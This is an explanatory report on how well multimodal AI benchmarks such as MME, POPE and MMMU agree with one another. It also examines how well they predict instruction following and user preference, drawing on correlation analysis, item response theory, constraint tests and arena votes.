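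Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranks above GPT-5 when every skill counts equally, but below it when every question does. GPT-5 is better at science and mathematics, expert knowledge, and medicine, so these three must carry more weight in the per-question average. The two averages rank all 27 models in nearly the same order (a Spearman correlation of 0.98), but again this correlation is a poor guide to the order of models with similar scores. The same choice of average arises in MME, which weights its subtasks equally even though they differ greatly in size.

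Filtering also lowered the average for expert knowledge from 72.9 to 40.3, while the average for visual logic, which was already low, fell from 31.1 to 22.5. A total from the full pool therefore overstated some skills much more than others.

### How strongly do benchmarks agree?

If two benchmarks always rank models in the same order, running both adds little. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, measure this overlap as follows:

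1. Rank the same n models on each benchmark.
2. For two benchmarks, take the difference d between each model's two ranks.
3. Calculate the Spearman correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].
4. Repeat this for every other benchmark and average the results. A high average means that a benchmark largely repeats the others.

The scores in *InternVL3.5* are enough to try this on MME, POPE and HallusionBench, using 16 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. InternVL3-1B, for example, is second on POPE and 15th on HallusionBench, so its d is 13 and it adds 169 to the sum. Over all 16 models the sum is 692, and

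ρ = 1 − 6 × 692 / (16 × 255) = −0.02

| Pair | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| MME and HallusionBench | 0.72 |
| MME and POPE | 0.41 |
| POPE and HallusionBench | −0.02 |

POPE and HallusionBench both use yes-or-no questions and are meant to measure hallucination, but their rankings of these models are uncorrelated. This gives little support for treating either as a general measure of hallucination. The result is rough, because with only 16 models the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about −0.5 to 0.5, and nine of the models come from the InternVL families. HallusionBench also includes charts, maps and illusions, which need skills that POPE doesn't test.

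Zhang and colleagues applied the method to MMBench's separate skills, using the 50 best and the 50 worst of more than 100 models. Most pairs of skills had correlations above 0.6 among the worst 50. The correlations were clearly lower among the best 50, where recognising celebrities correlated least with the other skills. Zhang and colleagues think that weak models improve at everything together, while strong ones have different strengths. Another possible explanation is that strong models' scores are closer together, so chance changes their order more often.

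They also looked for redundant questions within 18 benchmarks, including MME. On average, a random half of a benchmark's questions reproduced the full ranking of models with a correlation of at least 0.95. Predicting the models' actual scores with similar precision took over 90% of the questions. A developer who only needs a rough ranking could therefore run much shorter tests.

A benchmark can correlate weakly with others because it includes off-topic questions, rather than because it measures something valuable. Among four mathematics benchmarks, MathVista correlated least with the others, and 30–40% of its questions were about charts, scientific figures or general scenes. When Zhang and colleagues removed some of these questions, its correlation with the other three rose.

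*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) uses a stricter test on 12 benchmarks for robotics and spatial reasoning. It predicts scores on each benchmark from scores on the other 11, leaving out one model at a time and checking the prediction for that model. Only some of the benchmarks were easy to predict. MindCube was among the best predictors for seven of the other 11, so it could stand in for several of them in a quick test.

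### How many abilities are there?

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying factors that could explain the correlations among many tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation, which is about what would happen if every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.75.

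This doesn't show that models have a single ability. Height and reading skill would also be strongly correlated in a group of children aged 5 to 15, because both increase with age. Large and recent models are likewise better at most things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that Ilić and Gignac found that size accounted for a quarter of the variation in such a general factor.

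A general score can hide weaknesses in areas such as vision. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an analysis by Burnham in which two components explained most of the variation across AI benchmarks. The first was general ability. The second separated out models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. Burnham called this pattern "Claudiness" because it was common among Claude models.

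Studies of visual benchmarks have found more than one ability too, though they disagree on the details. In *DatBench*, scores on general questions correlated at 0.90 with scores on charts and at 0.76 with scores on mathematics. Scores on locating objects correlated at −0.29 with scores on understanding documents. The DatologyAI team takes this as a sign that training for one may harm the other, but with 26 models the confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.1, so there may be no relation. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) adapted psychological tests of visual skills for models. The overall score correlated at 0.81 with MMMU-Pro and at 0.93 with VisualPuzzles.

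Changing how long a model reasons separates abilities more directly, because everything else about the model stays the same. When Yuan and colleagues raised reasoning effort from low to high in five models, the science and mathematics score rose from 38.9 to 49.1, but the visual perception score rose only from 59.2 to 60.7. So reasoning and perception are at least partly separate, and a benchmark score that mixes them can rise without any improvement in perception.

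*DatBench* found an even larger contrast between reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts. In relative terms, the reasoning models scored 37% higher on mathematics but 54% lower on reading text in photographs. However, the two kinds of model were trained separately, and the 4,096-token output limit may have cut off some long answers.

### From whole benchmarks to single questions

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each model. In its usual form, the probability of a right answer is

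P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty, and a its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%.

The formula also shows why saturated questions are of little use. The information a question provides about a model's ability is a²P(1 − P). If the model has a 98% chance of answering correctly, this is about a thirteenth of what it would be at 50%, so a benchmark could need around 13 very easy questions to provide as much information as one well-matched question.

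Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, extended the method to images. They gave 24 models questions from MMMU, MathVista and SEED-Bench in four forms: complete, with only the image, with only the text, and with neither. They then split each model's ability into four parts:

ability on the complete question = base + image + text + cross-modal

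Cross-modal ability is what a model gains from combining image and text, beyond what it gets from each alone. The best model on MMMU had high cross-modal ability, while the second and third were good mainly with text. Their MMMU accuracy doesn't show this difference.

Uebayashi and colleagues also mixed the real questions with an equal number of bad ones, made by swapping images or texts between questions. They then used their method to choose a tenth of the mixed set, which nearly reproduced the models' original ranking. As with MMGist, the models differed widely in strength, which makes a ranking easier to recover.

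The estimates describe what models need to answer a question, which may differ from what people need. When crowd workers answered 200 questions from each benchmark with and without the image or text, the estimated cross-modal difficulty correlated only weakly with how much people gained from having both (0.35 on SEED-Bench, 0.08 on MMMU and −0.16 on MathVista). However, the workers are a poor standard for the harder questions, since they got 41% right on MMMU and 23% on MathVista, while the models averaged 52% on both.

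The results also depend on which models are included. If most of them read charts badly, for example, the method may wrongly estimate what a chart question requires. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, try to correct for this by adding an estimate based on the question's image, text and answer. They compared the results with human labels for 3,000 questions, which recorded whether people could answer from the image alone, from the text alone, from either one, or only from both together. Their method matched these labels better than Uebayashi and colleagues' method did.

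## Do the scores predict how well a model follows people's visual instructions?

The scores only roughly predict how well a model follows people's visual instructions. Models with much higher MMMU scores usually win more votes from users, but when two models are within five points of each other, the scores predict which one users will prefer little better than chance. There is less evidence on MME and POPE, and most of it suggests that their scores are poor predictors. In several experiments, training made models much better at following written constraints while their POPE scores hardly changed.

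### Open requests and reference answers

The first tests of visual instruction following compared a model's answer with a reference answer. Liu and colleagues tested the first LLaVA this way in 2023, using LLaVA-Bench. GPT-4 used a human description of each image to write the reference answer and to mark both answers from 1 to 10. The score is the model's marks as a percentage of the reference's, so a model that averages 6 when the reference averages 8 scores 75.

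This judge can use only what is in the description, so if the description leaves out a jar at the back of a shelf, a correct mention of the jar seems invented. VisIT-Bench, which Bitton and colleagues introduced the same year, reduces this problem by using descriptions that people wrote separately for each request. For a request about whether a wheelchair user could get into a shop, the description covers ramps and obstacles. People also checked the reference answers.

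Both tests score answers on overall quality. The judge isn't told to check each requirement separately, so a reply that exceeds a word limit can still score well.

### MIA-Bench and its points

For *MIA-Bench*, Qian, Ye and colleagues (2024) wrote requests by hand for 400 images. They split each request into parts and gave each part points, which add up to 10 per request. GPT-4o marks the replies. Describing the image is usually worth the most, at 4 or 6 points.

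One request asks the model to imagine being the dog in a photograph and list two objects it can see without moving its head, in bullet points and within 20 words. Four models received these marks:

| Part | Maximum | GPT-4o | InternVL-Chat-1.5 | XComposer2 | LLaVA-NeXT-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the dog can see | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two objects | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bullet points | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
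| At most 20 words | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

Three models scored 8 points each, but they made different mistakes. GPT-4o listed a car that was behind the dog's owner and out of the dog's view, InternVL mentioned three objects, and XComposer2 left out the bullet points. Only GPT-4o's mistake was about the picture. A model that ignored the picture could still earn 6 points from the three parts that don't depend on it.

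GPT-4o scored 88.6 on MIA-Bench, the highest of 29 models, with GPT-4o itself as the judge. To check for favouritism, Qian and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus mark its own replies and GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o still scored higher, by 89.8 to 85.9. Four versions of GPT-4o ranked eight models in nearly the same order, but the smallest version gave scores up to 10 points lower, so MIA-Bench scores are comparable only when the judge is the same.

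### What code can check

*MM-IFEngine* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents MM-IFEval, a benchmark with 32 kinds of constraint and three ways of checking them. It uses more than one method because GPT-4o is a poor judge of some constraints, such as whether a reply has exactly 56 words, that a short program can check reliably.

| Check | Kinds of constraint | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Code, sometimes with a judge | 10 | Paragraphs, word limits, decimal places, required words |
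| A judge reads the reply | 16 | Tense, language, a closing summary |
| A judge compares two replies | 6 | Tone, intended audience, playing a role |

The third method is for constraints that are hard to judge from one reply, such as using an encouraging tone. The model answers again without that constraint, and the judge decides whether the first reply meets it better.

In one item, the model must explain what might have led to a dog's behaviour in a picture while meeting eight constraints, none of which depends on the picture. Code can count the paragraphs (exactly three) and check that the word "sorry" appears at least twice. A judge checks the tenses, the use of bold, the closing summary and the use of "you". Comparing the answer with a second reply determines whether it suits a dog lover and sounds reassuring.

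MM-IFEval has 300 such questions and 100 "perception-level" questions that have a definite answer. Across the whole benchmark, questions have 5.1 constraints on average. One perception-level question asks for the letters that remain visible when the right half of a poster is covered, in order and separated by commas. The model must both read the poster and follow the format.

GPT-4o beat Qwen2-VL-7B by 71.5 to 42.7 on the first group of questions, but only by 44 to 40 on the second. The second group has 100 questions, so each score on it has a standard error of about 5 points, and Qwen2-VL-7B may have been just as good there. The overall scores, 64.6 and 42.0, mostly reflect how well the models obey textual constraints, which account for three quarters of the questions.

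### Constraints that depend on the picture

In *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs*, He, Ju and colleagues (2026) mainly complain that a reply can meet MM-IFEval's textual constraints and still contradict the image. Their benchmark, VC-IFEval, has 300 items with constraints that require looking at the image. For example, a request might be to describe a busy street but cover only what the pedestrians are doing.

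GPT-4o judges whether the reply meets the constraints. It then compares the reply with one that the same model wrote without the image. The score is the average of the two results:

score = ½ × (constraints met + comparisons won by the reply with the image)

If a model meets 60% of the constraints and its replies with the image beat its replies without it in 55% of the comparisons, it scores 57.5, the average of the two. The comparisons are meant to catch models that guess, but they also reward a model for answering badly without the image. If this model learned to decline when no image is present, its replies with the image would win almost every comparison, and its score would rise to about 80 even if those replies were no better than before. Human reviewers agreed with about 90% of GPT-4o's verdicts, so the judging seems sound.

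*MM-IFEval-Pro*, by contrast, scores replies using only code. Its 1,279 items have three constraints on average, and the score for each item is the share of constraints the reply meets. One item, in Chinese, shows a crowded supermarket and asks for a funny caption in exactly four sentences of 5 to 20 characters each. InternVL3.5-8B first wrote a single long sentence, then wrote four short ones after further training. The code can count sentences and characters, but it can't check whether the caption is funny or fits the picture.

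In another group of items, the picture contains a written task, such as classifying a restaurant review as positive or negative, but the user asks only for a transcription of the text. Qwen3-VL-8B replied "Negative", following the text in the picture instead of the user. A transcription passes if fewer than a tenth of its characters would have to change to match the original. This threshold catches a model that did the wrong task, but a transcription with a misread price can still pass.

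The same limits would apply to the shopper's request for a list of groceries under 5 euros. Code could check that the reply is a list and that its prices are in ascending order. But it could check those prices against the shelf only if someone had first recorded every label.

Other recent tests add demands. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) gives models standing rules in a system message, which a developer sets before the conversation, and checks whether they obey the rules and do the visual task accurately. *VCIFBench* (2026) covers video, with 40 types of constraint. In *MMMT-IF* (2024), instructions accumulate over a conversation, and code checks whether the model still follows them. In its analysis, models had more trouble finding an instruction again among the earlier messages than obeying it. In *MMIFEvol*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues criticise existing tests for not sorting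 their items by difficulty.

### How votes become a ranking

People can also judge models on their own requests. *WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WildVision-Arena, where a user uploads an image and chats with two unnamed models. The user then votes for the better reply, a tie or "both bad". The models' names appear only after the vote.

The votes become ratings through a formula borrowed from chess. For models A and B with ratings R_A and R_B,

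P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

GPT-4o had a rating of 1235 and GPT-4V had 1132, so the formula gives GPT-4o a 64% chance of winning. In the original Elo system, each result changes both ratings by an amount that depends on how surprising it was:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

With K set to 32, a win over GPT-4o would have raised GPT-4V's rating by about 21 points, while a loss would have lowered it by 11. Because the ratings change after each vote, the final ratings depend on the order of the votes. Lu and colleagues avoid this with the Bradley-Terry model, which finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together. A tie counts as half a win for each model.

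A single rating per model can't accurately predict the result of every pairing. GPT-4o won 77% of its contests with GPT-4V, while the ratings predicted 64%. Ratings also need many votes to be precise. Against equal opponents, a model's rating has a standard error of about 35 points after 100 contests and about 10 after 1,300. Idefics2 had 100 contests and a rating of 965, so its true rank could easily be several places higher or lower.

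*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method with more data. It contains 230,000 conversations from the Chatbot Arena website, 30,000 of them with votes. The site's image leaderboard had over 100,000 votes by October 2024.

### What votes reward

Users' votes are reasonably consistent with experts' judgements. In 100 VisionArena contests, users agreed with experts 72% of the time when ties were left out, and the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. But a preferred reply can still be inaccurate, and Chou and colleagues say that their ranking measures preference, not factual accuracy.

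They estimated the influence of style by adding it to the Bradley-Terry model:

log odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (difference in style)

For length, γ was 0.27 overall, 0.19 for homework and 0.46 for image descriptions. At these values, if two models are equally strong, a reply that is one unit longer on the study's normalised scale has a 57% chance of winning overall, 55% for homework and 61% for descriptions. Replies that named more specific people, places and things also did better, especially when users asked what something was.

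Length matters most for descriptions, probably because most models get the main content right, so voters have little else to compare. Users rated both replies bad in 11% of description contests, compared with 31% of homework contests. InternVL2-26B, which wrote unusually long replies, ranked ninth overall and seventh for descriptions, but it fell in the ranking when Chou and colleagues adjusted for style.

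A longer description may cover more of the picture, but a voter who skims it may miss an invented object. A student asking for homework help may not know which answer is right.

The voters and their requests are not typical either. Most VisionArena requests involved reading text, and many involved homework problems or diagrams. Chou and colleagues say that medical uses and help for people with visual impairments are underrepresented. The two platforms also differ. WildVision-Bench, which uses GPT-4o to judge answers to 500 requests from WildVision-Arena, had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the votes on that platform but only 0.80 with those on Chatbot Arena, though the two figures cover different sets of models.

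### MME, MMBench and MMMU against votes and constraints

Few studies have compared the popular suites with either kind of test. Qian and colleagues report both benchmark scores and MIA-Bench results for six models, five of which also have a WildVision rating.

| Model | MME | MMBench | MMMU | MIA-Bench | WildVision rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2328.7 | 83.3 | 69.1 | 88.6 | 1235 |
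| GPT-4V | 1926.6 | 77.0 | 56.8 | 86.1 | 1132 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1586.8 | 63.3 | 59.4 | 84.5 | 1100 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 2028.0 | 81.1 | 51.1 | 75.6 | 1059 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.5 | 2187.8 | 82.2 | 45.2 | 75.4 | not rated |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 1933.4 | 73.6 | 47.9 | 70.6 | 1061 |

Claude 3 Opus came last on MME and MMBench but third on MIA-Bench and with WildVision voters. InternVL-Chat-1.5 came second on both MME and MMBench but fifth on MIA-Bench. The rank correlations with MIA-Bench are 0.09 for MME, 0.31 for MMBench and 0.89 for MMMU. Across five models, MME's correlation with the WildVision ratings is 0.10.

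These figures are inconclusive because, with six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. MME's result also depends heavily on GPT-4V's zero on the celebrity questions. If GPT-4V had matched Gemini's 147 points there, MME's correlation with MIA-Bench would be 0.43. The table gives no reason to think MME predicts instruction following well, though it doesn't show that MME is useless for predicting it.

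The evidence on MMMU is better. Lu and colleagues list MMMU scores and ratings for 19 models, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.56 to 0.92. They also compared several benchmarks with the votes. Scores on MM-Vet, which has a language model grade free-form answers, matched the votes most closely, followed by MMMU and MMStar. That comparison included MMBench but not MME or POPE. None of these studies reports a correlation between POPE scores and either votes or constraint tests.

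Constraint tests and votes don't measure quite the same thing either. Across the 14 models whose names appear in both the MIA-Bench and WildVision results, scores on MIA-Bench, which is designed to test precise instructions, have a rank correlation of 0.72 with WildVision's vote-based ratings. The correlation for MMMU, a set of college exam questions, is about the same for those models, at 0.76.

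### The effect of very different models

The correlation of 0.81 may be a poor guide for choosing between models with similar MMMU scores, because it comes from 19 models whose scores vary widely, from 30.6% for InstructBLIP to 62.8% for GPT-4o. Eight of them scored above 47% and the other eleven scored below 39%. The correlation is 0.22 within the lower group and 0.76 within the upper group, though with only eight models the upper group's correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95.

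A simple calculation shows why this happens. Suppose that two tests both depend on a model's general ability, and that each also depends equally on something else, such as exam knowledge for one and writing style for the other. If V is the variance in general ability among the models and N is the variance of the other influence on each test, the correlation between the tests is

correlation = V / (V + N)

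For the same tests, the correlation is 0.8 when the models differ so much that V is four times N, but 0.2 when they are so similar that V is a quarter of N. Size is one source of such differences. Fu and colleagues note that larger language models do better on MIA-Bench, where versions of LLaVA-NeXT with 7, 13, 34 and 110 billion parameters scored 62, 69, 76 and 80.

Someone choosing between two models needs to know how often users prefer the one with the higher score. The 19 models form 171 pairs, two of which are tied on MMMU.

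| Difference on MMMU | Pairs | Voters' rating agrees with MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points or more | 113 | 110 (97%) |
| Less than 5 points | 56 | 30 (54%) |

Two of the three exceptions among the clear differences involve CogVLM, which voters rated above Claude 3 Haiku although it scored 18 points lower on MMMU. Chance explains some of the disagreement among the close pairs, because both the ratings and the scores contain errors. But a buyer comparing models faces the same errors, and a three-point lead on MMMU was almost no help in predicting which model these users would prefer.

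Training experiments allow a closer comparison because they start from the same model. Chou and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.2 11B on 100,000 VisionArena conversations and another on 100,000 examples from LLaVA's original training data. They compared both with Meta's instruction-tuned version.

| Version | MME | MMMU | WildVision-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's version | 1749 | 50.7 | 47.2 |
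| Trained on VisionArena | 1782 | 43.0 | 56.9 |
| Trained on LLaVA's data | 1330 | 27.9 | 10.4 |

The LLaVA version scores last by a wide margin on all three tests. The other two differ by 33 points on MME, a gap that a handful of answers in its small subtasks could produce. The version trained on VisionArena leads by almost 10 points on WildVision-Bench but scores lower on MMMU. GPT-4o judged the WildVision-Bench replies and also produced some of the VisionArena training conversations, so a shared style may have helped. Even so, neither the MME nor the MMMU scores would have shown that one version was much better at producing replies this judge prefers.

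### Better obedience with the same perception scores

Several research teams have trained models specifically to obey constraints and then rerun the older benchmarks. The table shows scores before and after training. The constraint scores come from each team's own test.

| Team and model | Constraint test | POPE | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 69.2 → 78.9 | 87.7 → 86.9 | 70.6 → 68.6 |
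| Ding and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 39.7 → 49.3 | 87.2 → 86.8 | 72.5 → 72.1 |
| Ding and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.0 → 52.2 | 86.3 → 85.7 | 81.0 → 81.3 |
| He and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 50.1 → 60.2 | 87.2 → 86.8 | 72.5 → 73.6 |
| He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.3 → 66.1 | 88.3 → 88.5 | 83.2 → 82.8 |
| *MM-IFEval-Pro*, Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.7 → 89.3 | not reported | 86.8 → 86.7 |
| *MM-IFEval-Pro*, InternVL3.5-8B | 64.6 → 87.6 | not reported | 82.4 → 82.6 |

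Obedience rose by 9 to 23 points, while POPE changed by at most 0.8 and MMBench by at most 2. A developer who looked only at POPE and MMBench would have concluded that the training did nothing or slightly harmed the model.

The training method helps explain this. Ding and colleagues used preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to favour the better one. They produced the worse answers by removing the constraints from the request while keeping the image, so the answers in each pair differed mainly in how well they followed the constraints. The models learned to keep to a paragraph count and a tone, but there is little sign that they got better at perceiving images. Their scores on MM-IFEval's perception-level questions stayed about the same, at 21 for LLaVA-NeXT-8B and 40 to 43 for Qwen2-VL-7B.

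He and colleagues' training included constraints that depend on the image, so it might also have improved perception. POPE would be poorly suited to detecting that improvement, because these models' scores of 87 and 88 are already close to the limit set by errors in its answer key.

The gains on the constraint tests come partly from training on similar material, since each team created its training data and its test in the same way. InternVL3.5-8B gained 23 points on MM-IFEval-Pro but only 3 on the older MM-IFEval and 2 on MIA-Bench. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained by He and colleagues scored 68.8 on VC-IFEval, while the much larger model that wrote its example answers scored 67.3.

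After the training described in *MM-IFEval-Pro*, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 0.3 points and InternVL3.5-8B lost 0.2, averaged over nine general benchmarks. The paper suggests that the training helped models on these benchmarks because they lost fewer points for badly formatted answers, but any benefit was tiny.

### Does visual training make a language model less obedient?

Training a language model to use images might make it worse at following written instructions. A direct test would compare the model's responses to the same text-only instructions before and after visual training. None of the studies above does this, so the evidence is indirect.

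The clearest sign comes from Qian and colleagues, who trained LLaVA-NeXT-13B on 5,000 examples with layered instructions. For a second version, they added the roughly 150,000 examples in LLaVA's original visual training data.

| Test | Before training | Layered instructions | Layered instructions and LLaVA's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to length limits | 69.9 | 86.8 | 74.7 |
| Mentioning or avoiding things | 75.0 | 81.0 | 66.4 |
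| MIA-Bench total | 69.2 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| POPE | 87.7 | 86.9 | 87.8 |

The extra visual data lowered the model's scores by 12 points on length limits and 15 on what to mention or avoid, while its POPE score rose by almost a point. MIA-Bench's total didn't reflect the losses either, because the model improved at reading text and at taking the viewpoint of someone in the picture. LLaVA's data contain few strict limits on the form of an answer, so they may have outweighed the small set of layered instructions.

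Ding and colleagues also tested their models on IFEval, a text-only test of verifiable constraints. LLaVA-NeXT-8B scored 50.7 before their preference training and 69.1 after it, while its POPE score fell from 87.2 to 86.8. Since the model gained 18 points from such short training, it probably already had the ability to follow instructions better. Earlier visual training may have suppressed that ability, but without an IFEval score for the original language model, we can't rule out that it was never there.

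Qian and colleagues found that models' MIA-Bench scores don't consistently correspond to their underlying language models' IFEval scores. A developer therefore can't assume that a visual model follows instructions as well as the language model it is built on, and would have to test the finished system on prompts that combine images with constraints.
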